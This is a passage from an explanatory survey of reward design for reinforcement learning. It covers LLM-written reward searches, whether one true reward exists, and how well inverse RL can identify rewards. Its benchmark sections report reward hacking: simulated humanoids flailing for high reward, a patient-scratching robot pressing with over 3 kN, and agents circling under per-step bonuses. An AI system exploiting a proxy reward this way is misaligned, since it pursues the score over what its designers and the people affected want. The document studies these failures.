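Researchers have proposed many variants of this loop, usually testing each with different models, tasks and amounts of training. In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View* introduced a benchmark called BIRD to compare them on equal terms. BIRD implements 14 published methods as settings of one program, so methods that share a step also share its code.

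The researchers compared six of the 14 methods on 21 simulated robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing all the rewards. Five of the methods trained 40 agents per search, while CARD trained only four. An automated version of REvolve, which used a benchmark score in place of people's comparisons, did best overall, losing only to RDA on the humanoid tasks. None of the others consistently beat the rest. CARD did worse, but by less than might be expected from a method that trained a tenth as many agents.

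The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices, some from published methods and some of their own, by switching each on in up to three methods across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- judging each agent by the version of it that scored highest on its own reward, instead of the last version;
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback;
- using success at the task as the score;
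- showing the language model the last four turns of the search.

Many plausible ideas, including several of the researchers' own, made no clear difference. The third item on the list also requires a success test, so it doesn't help when there isn't one.

Next, the researchers tried 24 modified versions of RDA and kept the best, which they call ERA-U. Among other changes, it shows the vision model the robot's measured state alongside the video. ERA-S is identical to ERA-U except that it ranks rewards by the benchmark's built-in reward. ERA-S came first in the overall ranking and ERA-U second, and both kept those places when the researchers excluded every task used during development.

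ERA-U is the best evidence that a search can work without a score, since it clearly outperformed every published supervised method except REvolve. But the researchers chose it from the 24 versions by its success rate on four tasks, so scores guided the method's design even though the search itself didn't use them.

They also measured how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's built-in reward, using a distance that ignores potential-based shaping. Across four methods and ten robot-arm tasks, the distance fell significantly in only 1 of the 40 combinations and rose in 10. Knowing how close a reward was to the built-in one was also almost no help in predicting how well the agent would do. These searches improve the agent without recovering the reward behind the score, so a good result is weak evidence that the reward code describes what people want.

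### High scores and strange gaits

To check whether high scores meant good behaviour, two of the study's researchers watched 257 clips of trained robots without knowing which method had produced them. They rated whether the robot completed the task and whether it did so naturally, meaning in the way they expected. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 for completion, based on the 24 clips that both rated, and 0.54 for naturalness, based on 17. These samples are small, and two researchers who know the tasks well may agree more than other people would.

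The completion ratings correlated well with the benchmark's scores on simple robot-arm tasks (0.78). The correlation was much weaker for robots that assist a patient (0.36) and for humanoids (0.26), partly because the camera often could not show whether a tool was touching its target.

In the humanoid tasks, the built-in reward was also flawed. Nine of the 67 humanoid clips earned more than 75% of the built-in reward for walking or crawling, but the raters found all nine unnatural, with robots that flailed instead of walking. The researchers then wrote two simple control programs, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reward as the trained robots, so the high scores were not due to a quirk of training.

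The most worrying case was a robot that had to scratch a simulated patient's itch. It scored well on the built-in reward, but it once pressed on the patient's arm with a force of over 3 kN, roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. It scored poorly on a separate reward in the same simulator, meant to reflect patients' preferences. A video can't show that force, so a vision model would probably miss it too unless it also received force measurements.

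Vision models also had trouble judging good behaviour. For high-scoring agents, Claude Opus 5's completion ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while human ratings differed by about 0.23. The model was therefore least reliable at telling a good agent from a very good one, which a search has to do in its later rounds.

Most people could judge walking or scratching at a glance if they had the right measurements, but someone reviewing a treatment plan might not know which measurement was missing.

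### Recovering reward code from demonstrations

A language model can write a reward function from examples of expert behaviour instead of from a score or a judge. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) combines this with inverse reinforcement learning, so the inferred reward is a readable program rather than a neural network.

GRACE gives a language model some expert trajectories, and the model writes several reward programs. The search scores each program $r$ by how well it separates the expert's states from those of an agent acting at random:

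$$f(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\bigl[\log D_r(s)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{other}}\bigl[\log(1 - D_r(s))\bigr]$$

$D_r$ is the discriminator from adversarial IRL, with the program replacing the neural network. The language model then receives states that a program scored wrongly and revises the code. If necessary, an agent trains with the best program as its reward function, and its behaviour provides new examples of what the expert would not do.

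With eight expert demonstrations per task, GRACE solved several grid puzzles that the adversarial method GAIL could not solve reliably with 2,000. In a task that involved opening two doors, agents trained with GRACE succeeded every time, while those trained with GAIL succeeded 37% of the time. Agents trained with GRACE usually did as well as agents trained on the true reward.

The researchers also invented puzzles that could not have appeared in the public code used to train the language model. They highlight two of these. On one, GRACE reached 35%, compared with 79% for the true reward, and on the other both reached only 9%. Some of GRACE's efficiency may therefore come from the language model's familiarity with well-known puzzles. GRACE also did worse than GAIL on a simulated humanoid, perhaps because language models are poor at handling the long lists of numbers that describe its state.

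GRACE had a further advantage in the grid puzzles. Unlike a drive or a course of treatment, each puzzle ends when the agent succeeds, so the researchers could treat the last state of every demonstration as an example of success.

GRACE also has the same ambiguity as other methods that learn from demonstrations. A program has perfect accuracy if it gives every expert state a higher value than every other state, almost regardless of how much higher. In the car example, an expert could at least find the crash penalty in the code and object to it, which is much harder with a neural network.

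### Diagnosing rewards that fail

Scores and videos show that a reward has failed, but the language model also needs information about what went wrong. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines shaping rewards that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for grid puzzles and identifies two common faults. One is "reward flooding", where small rewards for each step outweigh the reward for finishing. In one puzzle, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and the model's reward function gave 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time. The other fault is misreading the simulator, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for different actions. More rarely, the added rewards were too small to have any effect.

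Wang and colleagues then had the model revise its reward after short trial runs. If the agent earned a high reward but rarely succeeded, a program warned of reward hacking. If both were low, it warned that the shaping was too weak. The table shows success rates on two puzzles:

| What the language model did | Key and door | Key in a corridor of rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no added reward) | 2.3% | 11.7% |
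| Wrote one reward | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revised it using success rates and rewards only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Also had a list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Also had the program's warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The list of common faults accounts for much of the gain, and the further improvement from the warnings could have been due to chance. In a stricter test on both puzzles, the researchers gave three language models the list and a full description of the simulator before their first attempt. Revising the reward then changed the success rate by between -5.6 and +15.7 percentage points, and none of the six differences was statistically reliable. Clear instructions at the start may therefore provide most of the benefit of diagnosis.

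The warnings were also unreliable on tasks without a success test. A simulated one-legged hopping robot earns reward for speed and has no such test, so the program recorded a success rate of zero and warned of reward hacking every time. The language model responded by deleting useful parts of its reward. The hopper ended with an average return of 525, while one trained for just as long on the standard reward reached 882. Wang and colleagues replaced the warning with one based on whether returns were falling, which stopped the false alarms but did not improve the hopper.

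A reward can also look bad because the agent is still too weak to benefit from it. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *RHYVE*, using a robot arm that has to open a cabinet. They copied a partly trained agent, trained each copy briefly on a different reward and compared the results. Early in training, the rankings were unstable or favoured a reward for getting roughly the right movement. Later, a reward closer to the real task consistently ranked first. If this is common, a search like Eureka's, which trains every candidate from scratch and keeps only the winner, may discard rewards that would have been best later in training.

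Switching from the first reward to the second gave a final success score of 0.163, compared with 0.022 for using the second throughout. Both scores are low, and the best time to switch varied when language models wrote the rewards. Wu, Zheng and colleagues' method compares the copies using a common measure of success, which Eureka also requires.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from robots and puzzles. In one of the few medical tests, *medR* had several language models write reward code for clinical tasks without repeated training and revision, and the results were consistently worse than those of its own method. For sepsis, a reward written by GPT-5 scored 0.73 for survival but only 0.50 for competence, which *medR* interprets as a sign of inefficient or unsafe amounts of treatment. Similarly, in the tests of EARS, language models often did badly at turning priorities into a reward. But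 the measures of survival and competence were *medR*'s own, and a hospital that weighed them differently could rank the same rewards differently.

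## The case that there is no single reward to find

Every method described so far tries to find one reward function, or a good substitute for it. These methods may struggle because no such reward exists. The opposing view is Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis, that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences a reward can express. They gave five conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for the hypothesis to hold, but neither confirmed nor refuted it.

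### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling and colleagues start with a person's preferences between histories, meaning everything an agent observes and does, and between gambles over histories. The first four conditions are the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of modern utility theory:

- **Completeness.** Given any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
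- **Transitivity.** Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence.** Someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

In the car example, continuity means that at some risk of a crash, driving is exactly as good as staying parked. Without continuity, the indifference points used earlier to check rewards would not exist.

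If all four conditions hold, there is a utility function $u$ that gives each history a number, and the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A designer could then reward each step with the change in $u$. But this reward may depend on the whole history, so it may not be a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

The fifth condition, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, closes this gap. If the same step $t$ comes before two possible futures $A$ and $B$, it must scale the difference between them by a fixed factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1:

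$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\bigl[u(A) - u(B)\bigr]$$

The past can therefore make the choice between two futures matter less, but it can't change which one is better. It follows that $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$ for any later history $h$. This is the usual discounted return, except that the discount factor can vary by step. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) had already derived a similar formula from what it calls memoryless preferences.

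The theorem also works in reverse, so anyone who writes a Markov reward commits the agent to all five conditions.

### Tasks that depend on earlier actions

Some very simple tasks break the fifth condition. Suppose a car drives along two stretches of an empty, unmarked road. It may keep left on both or keep right on both, but it must not switch sides. Let $L_1$ and $R_1$ be the rewards for keeping left and right on the first stretch, and $L_2$ and $R_2$ the rewards on the second. Then

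$$(L_1 + L_2) + (R_1 + R_2) = (L_1 + R_2) + (R_1 + L_2)$$

The left side is the sum of the scores for the two acceptable drives, and the right side is the sum for the two bad ones. Since the sums are equal, the acceptable drives can't both score higher than the bad ones, whatever the four scores are.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved that such tasks exist in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). One of their examples has two states and requires a different action in each. No Markov reward captures this task, for the same reason. Another example requires the agent to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, but allows any direction.

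This kind of failure is often easy to repair. If the state also records which side the car chose first, the designer can penalise switching. The task shows only that the state was missing information the reward needed, so it is not evidence that people's values conflict.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a reward for a task or establishes that none exists. One version takes a list of acceptable policies and compares them with policies that differ from one of them by a single action. That version would be hard to use in medicine, where nobody can supply the list.

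They also prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This is a problem for independent reward design, because there might be no single true reward to infer.

### Preferences with gaps

Completeness is harder to defend as a description of people. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that completeness rules out incomparable values, and give happiness and justice as a possible example. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise argue that some human values have no common scale.

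Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. Suppose a doctor cannot rank treatment A, which prolongs life, against treatment B, which leaves the patient more comfortable. If A were improved slightly to add another week of life, a doctor who had been indifferent would now prefer A, but a doctor who could not compare the two may still be unable to choose.

No single reward can represent the judgement of a doctor who cannot rank treatments A and B, and still cannot rank them after A is improved. If the reward scores A and B equally, it must score the improved A above B, which the doctor did not do. If it scores A and B differently, it ranks two treatments that the doctor could not rank.

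A set of rewards can represent such preferences if one option counts as better only when every reward in the set agrees. Suppose the set contains every crash penalty from 40 to 190. The car should then drive at a 5% risk and park at 20%, but at 10% the rewards disagree, so neither option counts as better.

In an earlier section, we inferred the same range from an expert's two choices. That range reflected our ignorance of a number we could learn by asking more questions, whereas here the expert has no such number. A program that keeps asking will still get answers, but they may depend on how it words the question. The objection to assistance games described earlier is based on the same worry.

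### Three experts, three treatments

A group may have no consistent ranking even if each member does. Suppose three experts rank three treatments for the same patient:

| Expert | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Surgery | Drugs | Monitoring |
| 2 | Drugs | Monitoring | Surgery |
| 3 | Monitoring | Surgery | Drugs |

Two of the three prefer surgery to drugs, two prefer drugs to monitoring, and two prefer monitoring to surgery. No single reward can reproduce these majorities, because it would have to score surgery above drugs, drugs above monitoring and monitoring above surgery. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses the same pattern of rankings to explain how such cycles arise.

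If a program fits the Bradley-Terry model to all nine of the experts' comparisons, symmetry makes the three treatments' rewards equal. The model predicts an even split on every pair, although the experts split two to one. An agent trained on this reward has no reason to choose any treatment over another.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward can represent majority preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. When three people rank three options at random, a cycle appears in 12 of the 216 possible cases, or 5.6%. Liu and colleagues prove that, with three or more people, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of options grows. Their proof also covers rankings that tend to favour better options.

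A cycle among poor answers would do little harm, because a good agent would avoid them all. But Liu and colleagues also show that, under similar assumptions, it becomes unlikely that any one option beats every other by a majority.

Real experts may agree more than this model assumes. *TASTE* (2026) tested professional designers' judgements of AI-generated designs on nine criteria. Random rankings would have produced cycles 21.1% of the time. The actual rate was no higher on any criterion and significantly lower on four, which suggests the designers shared a weak common ranking.

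Developers sometimes treat cycles as mistakes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) corrects comparisons that form cycles or gives them less weight when they contradict a trusted reward model. This makes sense if somebody clicked the wrong answer, but none of the three experts in the table made a mistake.

Nash learning from human feedback does not need a reward. It trains a model to give answers that people would prefer to those of a rival model trained in the same way. In the example, the solution is to recommend each treatment a third of the time. Liu and colleagues see this variety as a way to preserve minority preferences. That may suit questions of opinion, but a patient would probably want surgery to be recommended for a better reason than chance.

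### What preference learning does with disagreement

Most preference learning combines everyone's answers without recording who gave them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They prove that the standard method then ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

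Suppose three of five doctors rank treatment A first, B second and C third, and the other two rank B first, C second and A third. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so its average share of the vote is 60%. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%. The learned reward therefore ranks B highest, although most doctors prefer A. If nobody had asked about C, the reward would have ranked A above B, so a developer can change the ranking of two treatments by adding a third to the questions.

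The doctors could exploit this. If two of the three who prefer A falsely said that C was better than B, B's average would fall to 50% and A would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people who give feedback have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose users are mostly well off and would mostly rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose the information makes the 80% of users who don't need it worse off by 1 point each and the other 20% better off by 20 points each. The average benefit is $0.2 \times 20 - 0.8 \times 1 = 3.2$ points, but the chatbot learns to leave the information out because four in five users prefer that.

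Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking of options by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many are collected. The standard method recovers it in some cases, for example when people's disagreement follows the same well-behaved random pattern for every option.

One proposed method learns a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign to the developer that people may be judging the option differently. The method was tested on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The standard reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on 25.1% of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. One version of the method reduced this to 13.4% by scoring each answer near the bottom of its range. That version's accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with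 68.2% for the standard model.

Caution of this kind penalises anything controversial. In the Pell Grant example, it might remove the information because users disagree about it. A developer still has to find out why people disagree, as with the physicians who differed on more than a fifth of the HealthBench marks.

### Keeping several rewards

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives a separate reward for each goal, rather than one reward that combines the goals in advance. The program finds the Pareto front, which is the set of policies that can't be improved on one goal without doing worse on another, and people choose from that set.

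If half of the car's trips again carry a 5% risk of a crash and half a 20% risk, it has four simple policies:

| When the car drives | Trips that end in arrival | Trips that end in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% |
| Only at 5% risk | 47.5% | 2.5% |
| Only at 20% risk | 40% | 10% |
| Always | 87.5% | 12.5% |

The third policy has fewer arrivals and more crashes than the second, so the program can discard it without being told how to weigh crashes against arrivals. The stakeholders can then choose among the other three by looking at what each would do.

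This approach can also find policies that no weighted sum would select. Röpke (2026), in *Thinking in Trade-Offs*, gives an example with traffic lights. One setting causes a ten-minute delay and scores 9 for safety, another causes eight minutes and scores 7, and a third causes nine minutes and scores 7.5. No setting is both faster and safer than another. The first setting beats the third if a minute of delay is worth less than 1.5 safety points, and the second beats the third if a minute is worth more than 0.5. At least one of these conditions always holds, so no weight makes the third setting best. A city that wants the safest setting with a delay of at most nine minutes would still choose it.

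A city could do even better by alternating between the first two settings, which would average nine minutes and a safety score of 8. Alternating doesn't help with a choice someone makes only once, such as a patient's choice of operation.

Limits like the city's can also break the independence condition. Suppose a regulator wants as many arrivals as possible, with crashes on no more than 5% of trips. Service A arrives on 50% of trips and crashes on 4%, while service B arrives on 90% and crashes on 6%. Only A is allowed. But if each service keeps its cars parked on half of all trips, the crash rates fall to 2% and 3%. Both are then allowed, and B is better because it arrives more often. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* uses a similar example to show that preferences with such limits may not fit any reward.

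A strict order of priority breaks the continuity condition. If avoiding crashes always comes first, no number of arrivals justifies any risk, and the car never drives. When criteria are yes-or-no, large enough weights can express strict priorities, but designers can still get the scoring wrong. *EvoIdeator* (2026) rewards scientific ideas for meeting five primary and four secondary criteria. It counts only the primary criteria if an idea meets at least four of them, and otherwise counts all nine. An idea that meets every criterion therefore scores 5, while one that meets three primary and all four secondary criteria scores 7. Giving each primary criterion a weight of 5 and each secondary one a weight of 1 would have expressed the priority correctly.

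*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) also argues for separate rewards on practical grounds. The engineers who build a self-driving car are usually not experts in ethics or law, so other people should choose the trade-offs. If priorities change, those people can switch to another policy that the program has already found. They can also see which trade-off led to a bad result.

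But separate rewards do not remove the problem of choosing what to measure, because each goal still needs a proxy that an agent might exploit. The Pareto front can also be too large to compute, especially with many goals.

Averages can mislead as well. Suppose a treatment gives half of patients a long life in severe pain and the other half a short, comfortable one. The average looks balanced, but no patient gets a balanced result. Röpke therefore distinguishes between judging each outcome before averaging and judging only the averages, since the two can lead to different policies.

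### Experts who want different things

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can also allow for more than one reward. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that experts fall into groups with different preferences but obey the same hard limits. Their program alternates between estimating how likely each demonstration is to come from each group and updating each group's weights with maximum-entropy IRL. It also looks for states that all the experts seem to avoid.

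They tested it on a small grid with ten demonstrations by an expert who preferred grass and ten by one who preferred rocks, without labelling whose was whose. The program learned separate weights for the two experts and correctly inferred that water was off limits. But it also marked some harmless squares as forbidden because neither expert had visited them.

The program needs enough behaviour from each expert to tell the groups apart. If half of all drivers always drive at a 10% risk and half never do, observing one choice per driver gives the same data as a single group choosing at random.

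The best action may also depend on what someone else does, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In another of Röpke's examples, two neighbouring traffic lights each choose a short or long green phase, and each is rewarded only for reducing its own delay. If both choose short, each has a delay of 20, and if both choose long, each has a delay of 30. If they choose differently, the light with the long phase has a delay of 15 and the other has a delay of 25.

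Each light should choose long if the other chooses short, and vice versa. This gives two stable outcomes, called Nash equilibria, each favouring a different light. The total delay is 40 in both, so adding the two rewards together doesn't show which is better.

### Why state a single reward anyway?

Defenders of a single reward reply that an agent has to act, so it makes trade-offs whether or not anyone states them. At a 10% risk, the car must either drive or park. Driving makes sense only if the crash penalty is at most 90, and parking only if it is at least 90. Even stakeholders who choose from a Pareto front reveal something about their weights. If they care only about the averages, choosing to drive only at a 5% risk implies the range calculated earlier, of 4 to 19 arrivals per crash. Defenders argue that it is better to write the weights down, so that others can object to them.

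A single score also prevents an agent from cycling among the same options. In an example from *TAME* (2026), three options each score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three criteria, but in different orders. A program that accepts any change that improves most of the criteria moves from the first option to the second, then to the third, then back to the first, and so on forever. A program that accepts only a higher average stays where it is, because all three averages are 0.6. However, weighting the criteria equally is still somebody's judgement.

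Some defenders go further and argue that rational agents must have a utility function. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* is more careful and assumes that people can express their goals rationally. It notes that irrational behaviour doesn't refute this assumption, because having a goal is different from pursuing it well. But a doctor who cannot rank two treatments, or a regulator who sets a firm limit on crashes, may not be making a mistake.

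The argument that every action implies a trade-off is a good reason to make the trade-off public, but it doesn't show that people had a number in mind before they chose, or that they would use the same number in another situation. Vamplew and colleagues' proposal also makes trade-offs public by showing people the results of each policy before they decide.

The two sides therefore disagree most about how to settle a case like the 10% risk. If each stakeholder has a true crash penalty, the designer should ask more questions to estimate it more accurately. If not, someone with authority must choose one, and two cities could reasonably choose differently. A single reward can be useful in either case, but without a true penalty it records a decision, and data about the experts could not show that the decision was correct.

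## Can behaviour show which reward is the right one?

Suppose an expert does have a single true reward, despite the arguments in the previous section. A program that watches the expert may still fail to find it, because different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. The program may also be wrong about how the expert turns a reward into behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much harm each problem can do.

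### Rewards that no behaviour can tell apart

We first assume that the program has unlimited data and the right behavioural model. Most IRL methods model the expert in one of three ways. An optimal expert always takes an action with the highest expected return. A Boltzmann-rational expert takes better actions more often, with probabilities that depend exponentially on their expected returns. An entropy-maximising expert, assumed in maximum-entropy IRL, maximises the return plus a bonus for varied behaviour. This expert in effect allows for later mistakes, so it may choose a direct train over a slightly faster route with several connections.

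Skalse and Abate prove that exactly two kinds of change to the reward, alone or combined, leave the behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational or entropy-maximising expert unchanged. One is potential-based shaping. The other is moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward.

The car shows how drastic the second kind of change can be. At a 5% risk of a crash, a reward of 10 for arriving and -50 for crashing makes driving worth

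$$0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 50 = 7$$

A reward of 5 for arriving and 45 for crashing also makes a trip with a 5% crash risk worth 7. If every trip in the program's data has that risk, the program cannot distinguish an expert who dreads crashes from one who enjoys them.

An optimal expert's behaviour narrows down the reward even less. One can assign almost any long-run values to the states, then adjust the rewards so that the same actions stay best. The behaviour doesn't show how much better those actions are, which is why two choices by a perfect driver could only place the crash penalty between 40 and 190. If two routes are equally good and the expert always takes the same one, the program also can't determine whether the other is worse.

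An expert who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who never does. Suppose an expert with a noise level $\beta$ of 5 drives on 69% of trips that carry a 10% risk of a crash, and parks on the rest. The expert must value driving $5 \times \log(0.69/0.31) = 4$ points more than parking. If arriving is worth 10 and parking 0, the crash penalty is 50. We can calculate this only if we know the noise level.

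### When the ambiguity does harm

The ambiguity is harmless if the agent stays in the environment where the program watched the expert. For the two noisy models, Skalse and Abate show that all the rewards consistent with the behaviour rank policies in the same order. For an optimal expert, the rewards consistent with its behaviour share the same best policies but may rank the others differently.

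Two rewards that agree in one environment can disagree in a new one. If the risk of a crash is 20%, driving is worth -2 under the reward that penalises crashes and 13 under the one that gives 45 points for a crash.

Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour alone can't guarantee a small error, even when the new environment is nearly the same as the old one. However small the change in how the world responds to actions, some of the rewards consistent with the behaviour are as far apart as two rewards can be on Skalse and Abate's measure of distance. In their example, a robot moves on a slippery grid where each step may slide diagonally. Two rewards both favour moving right on this grid, but once the floor is no longer slippery, one still favours moving right and the other favours moving left.

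Changing only the discount factor can have the same effect. Suppose a direct route earns 10 points and a two-leg detour earns nothing. If we add 990 points to the first leg of the detour and subtract 1,000 from the second, the detour is still worth $990 - 0.99 \times 1000 = 0$ with a discount factor of 0.99, so an expert still takes the direct route. With a discount factor of 0.95, the detour is worth 40, so an agent trained on this reward will take it. Larger numbers would produce the same reversal for discount factors that are much closer together.

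These are worst cases, and no one would seriously propose a reward that gives 990 points for starting a detour. But the theorems show that the program can't reject such a reward from the behaviour alone. Skalse and Abate note that better guarantees may be possible if the true reward is likely to be simple and the program favours simple rewards.

### Watching the expert in several environments

A program can narrow the set of rewards by watching the same expert where the risks are different. Write $A$ for the value of arriving and $C$ for the crash penalty, and assume that both are the same everywhere. If the expert's choices show that driving is worth 7 at a 5% risk and -2 at a 20% risk, then

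$$0.95A - 0.05C = 7 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.8A - 0.2C = -2$$

The only solution is $A = 10$ and $C = 50$.

Haoyang Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that combining environments reduces ambiguity about the reward for entropy-maximising experts. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) summarise this line of work in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, writing that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant.

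The size of the difference in risk between the two environments matters because real estimates contain errors. If the second environment has a 20% risk and the program overestimates the value of driving there by 0.1, the equations give a crash penalty of 49.4 instead of 50. If the risk there is 6%, the same error gives a penalty of 40.5.

Demonstrations are expensive, so Villin and colleagues let the program choose where to watch the expert next. It starts by cycling through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. Then it repeatedly picks the environment $P$ with the largest information gain:

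$$g(P) = \bigl\lVert H^{-1/2}\, H_P\, H^{-1/2} \bigr\rVert$$

The matrix $H_P$ measures how strongly the expert's behaviour in $P$ would respond to small changes in each part of the reward. $H$ is the sum of these matrices over all demonstrations so far. The inverse covers only the parts of the reward that some available environment can reveal. The gain is large when behaviour in $P$ depends on parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain.

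Villin and colleagues prove that, after the initial cycling, the agent's greatest loss in any available environment shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate does not depend on the number of environments. In an environment outside the set, the agent may also suffer a loss that no amount of data can remove, because the available environments do not reveal every part of the reward that matters there.

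The researchers tested the method with simulated experts. In one experiment, the program could choose among 100 small mazes. When it chose actively from the start, it performed as well after 20 demonstrations as a program that cycled through the mazes did after 100. A version that cycled first and then chose actively lacked this early advantage, and it matched the fully active version only after about 60 demonstrations.

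In another experiment, the program learned from ten randomly generated environments that differed to varying degrees. The worst loss across 1,000 new environments was 0.13 for active choice from the start, 0.20 for cycling and 0.24 for learning in a single environment. When all ten environments revealed the same information about the reward, choosing among them made no difference.

The program often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The simulated expert then wandered at random, which showed that no reachable square was better than any other. A human driver who found every road closed would probably go home, and a program that assumed random wandering would then conclude that home was valuable. The method relies on the behavioural model even more than ordinary IRL does, because it also uses the model to choose which demonstrations to request. Villin and colleagues assume that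 the expert fits the model and that the noise level is known. They prove that if the expert does not fit the model, the extra error is proportional to how far the expert falls short of the model's optimum.

Choosing environments is reasonable in a driving simulator. In medicine, doctors can't make patients sicker to see how a colleague would respond.

### Fixing part of the reward in advance

Economists face the same ambiguity when they study repeated choices, such as when to replace a bus engine. They usually remove it by fixing the reward of one action in every state before looking at the data. With this anchor, behaviour in one environment is enough to determine the remaining rewards.

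Suppose that parking always earns 0 and that an entropy-maximising driver has a noise level of 1. As in the earlier proof about fine-tuning, the log-probability of an action is its long-run value minus the value of the state. For parking, this gives

$$V(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[V(s') \mid s, \text{park}\bigr] - \log \pi(\text{park} \mid s)$$

There is one such equation for each state, and together they have exactly one solution when $\gamma$ is below 1. The reward of every other action then follows:

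$$r(s, a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[V(s') \mid s, a\bigr]$$

The program also needs the discount factor, the noise level and the probabilities of moving between states. Even then, it infers only the average reward of each action. It would infer that driving at a 5% risk has an average reward of 7, but not how much of that comes from arriving. The calculations with the crash penalty needed a second fixed value, 10 for arriving.

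An anchor is a judgement about values, and behaviour in that environment can't test it. Parking may be worth about 0 to someone going shopping, but not to someone on the way to hospital. If the anchor is wrong, the program changes the other rewards to compensate. The resulting rewards still explain the expert's behaviour and rank policies correctly in the same environment, so the mistake may only appear when the agent moves to a new environment.

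### Values or mistakes?

So far, the program has known how the expert's choices depend on the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens when it has to work this out too. They call the link between reward and behaviour a planner. A planner $p$ takes a reward $R$ and produces a policy, so the program has to find a pair that satisfies

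$$p(R) = \pi$$

where $\pi$ is the policy it observes.

For any reward at all, some planner will produce the observed behaviour. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. Without an assumption about the planner, then, behaviour can't rule out a single reward. The table shows three drivers who make the same choices for very different reasons:

| Driver | Arriving | Crashing | How the driver chooses | Value of driving at 5% risk | Value of driving at 20% risk |
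|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 10 | -50 | Best option | 7 (drives) | -2 (parks) |
| Anti-rational | -10 | 50 | Worst option | -7 (drives) | 2 (parks) |
| No goal | 0 | 0 | Fixed habit | 0 (drives) | 0 (parks) |

Watching these drivers in more environments would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the program already has a full description of what the person would do in every situation, and the reward is still ambiguous.

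Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Their argument that this doesn't help has three steps:

1. Every compatible pair can reproduce the person's behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than a description of that behaviour.
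2. The driver with no goal is almost as simple as that. The planner is the behaviour itself, and the reward is zero everywhere. This pair is therefore among the simplest.
3. Turning the rational driver into the anti-rational one only requires reversing two signs, so these two pairs are about equally simple.

The argument assumes a programming language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that simplicity does not identify the right reward even when running time is taken into account.

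They also argue that the true pair is probably much more complicated than the pair with no goal, because it has to specify all of a person's biases. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant numbers affected how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to include such details. This is a conjecture, not a theorem. Even if it is wrong, comparing simplicity cannot distinguish a reward from its opposite.

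The same problem arises with mistakes more plausible than anti-rationality. Suppose a driver thinks every risk is twice as high as it is. If they drive when the true risk is 5% and park when it is 20%, their crash penalty is between 15 and 90. The same choices by a driver with accurate beliefs would imply a penalty between 40 and 190. At a true risk of 10%, driving is worthwhile for any penalty below 90. An agent should therefore drive at that risk if the driver's caution comes from a false belief, but we can't say what it should do if the caution reflects the driver's values.

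### Using outside knowledge of human error

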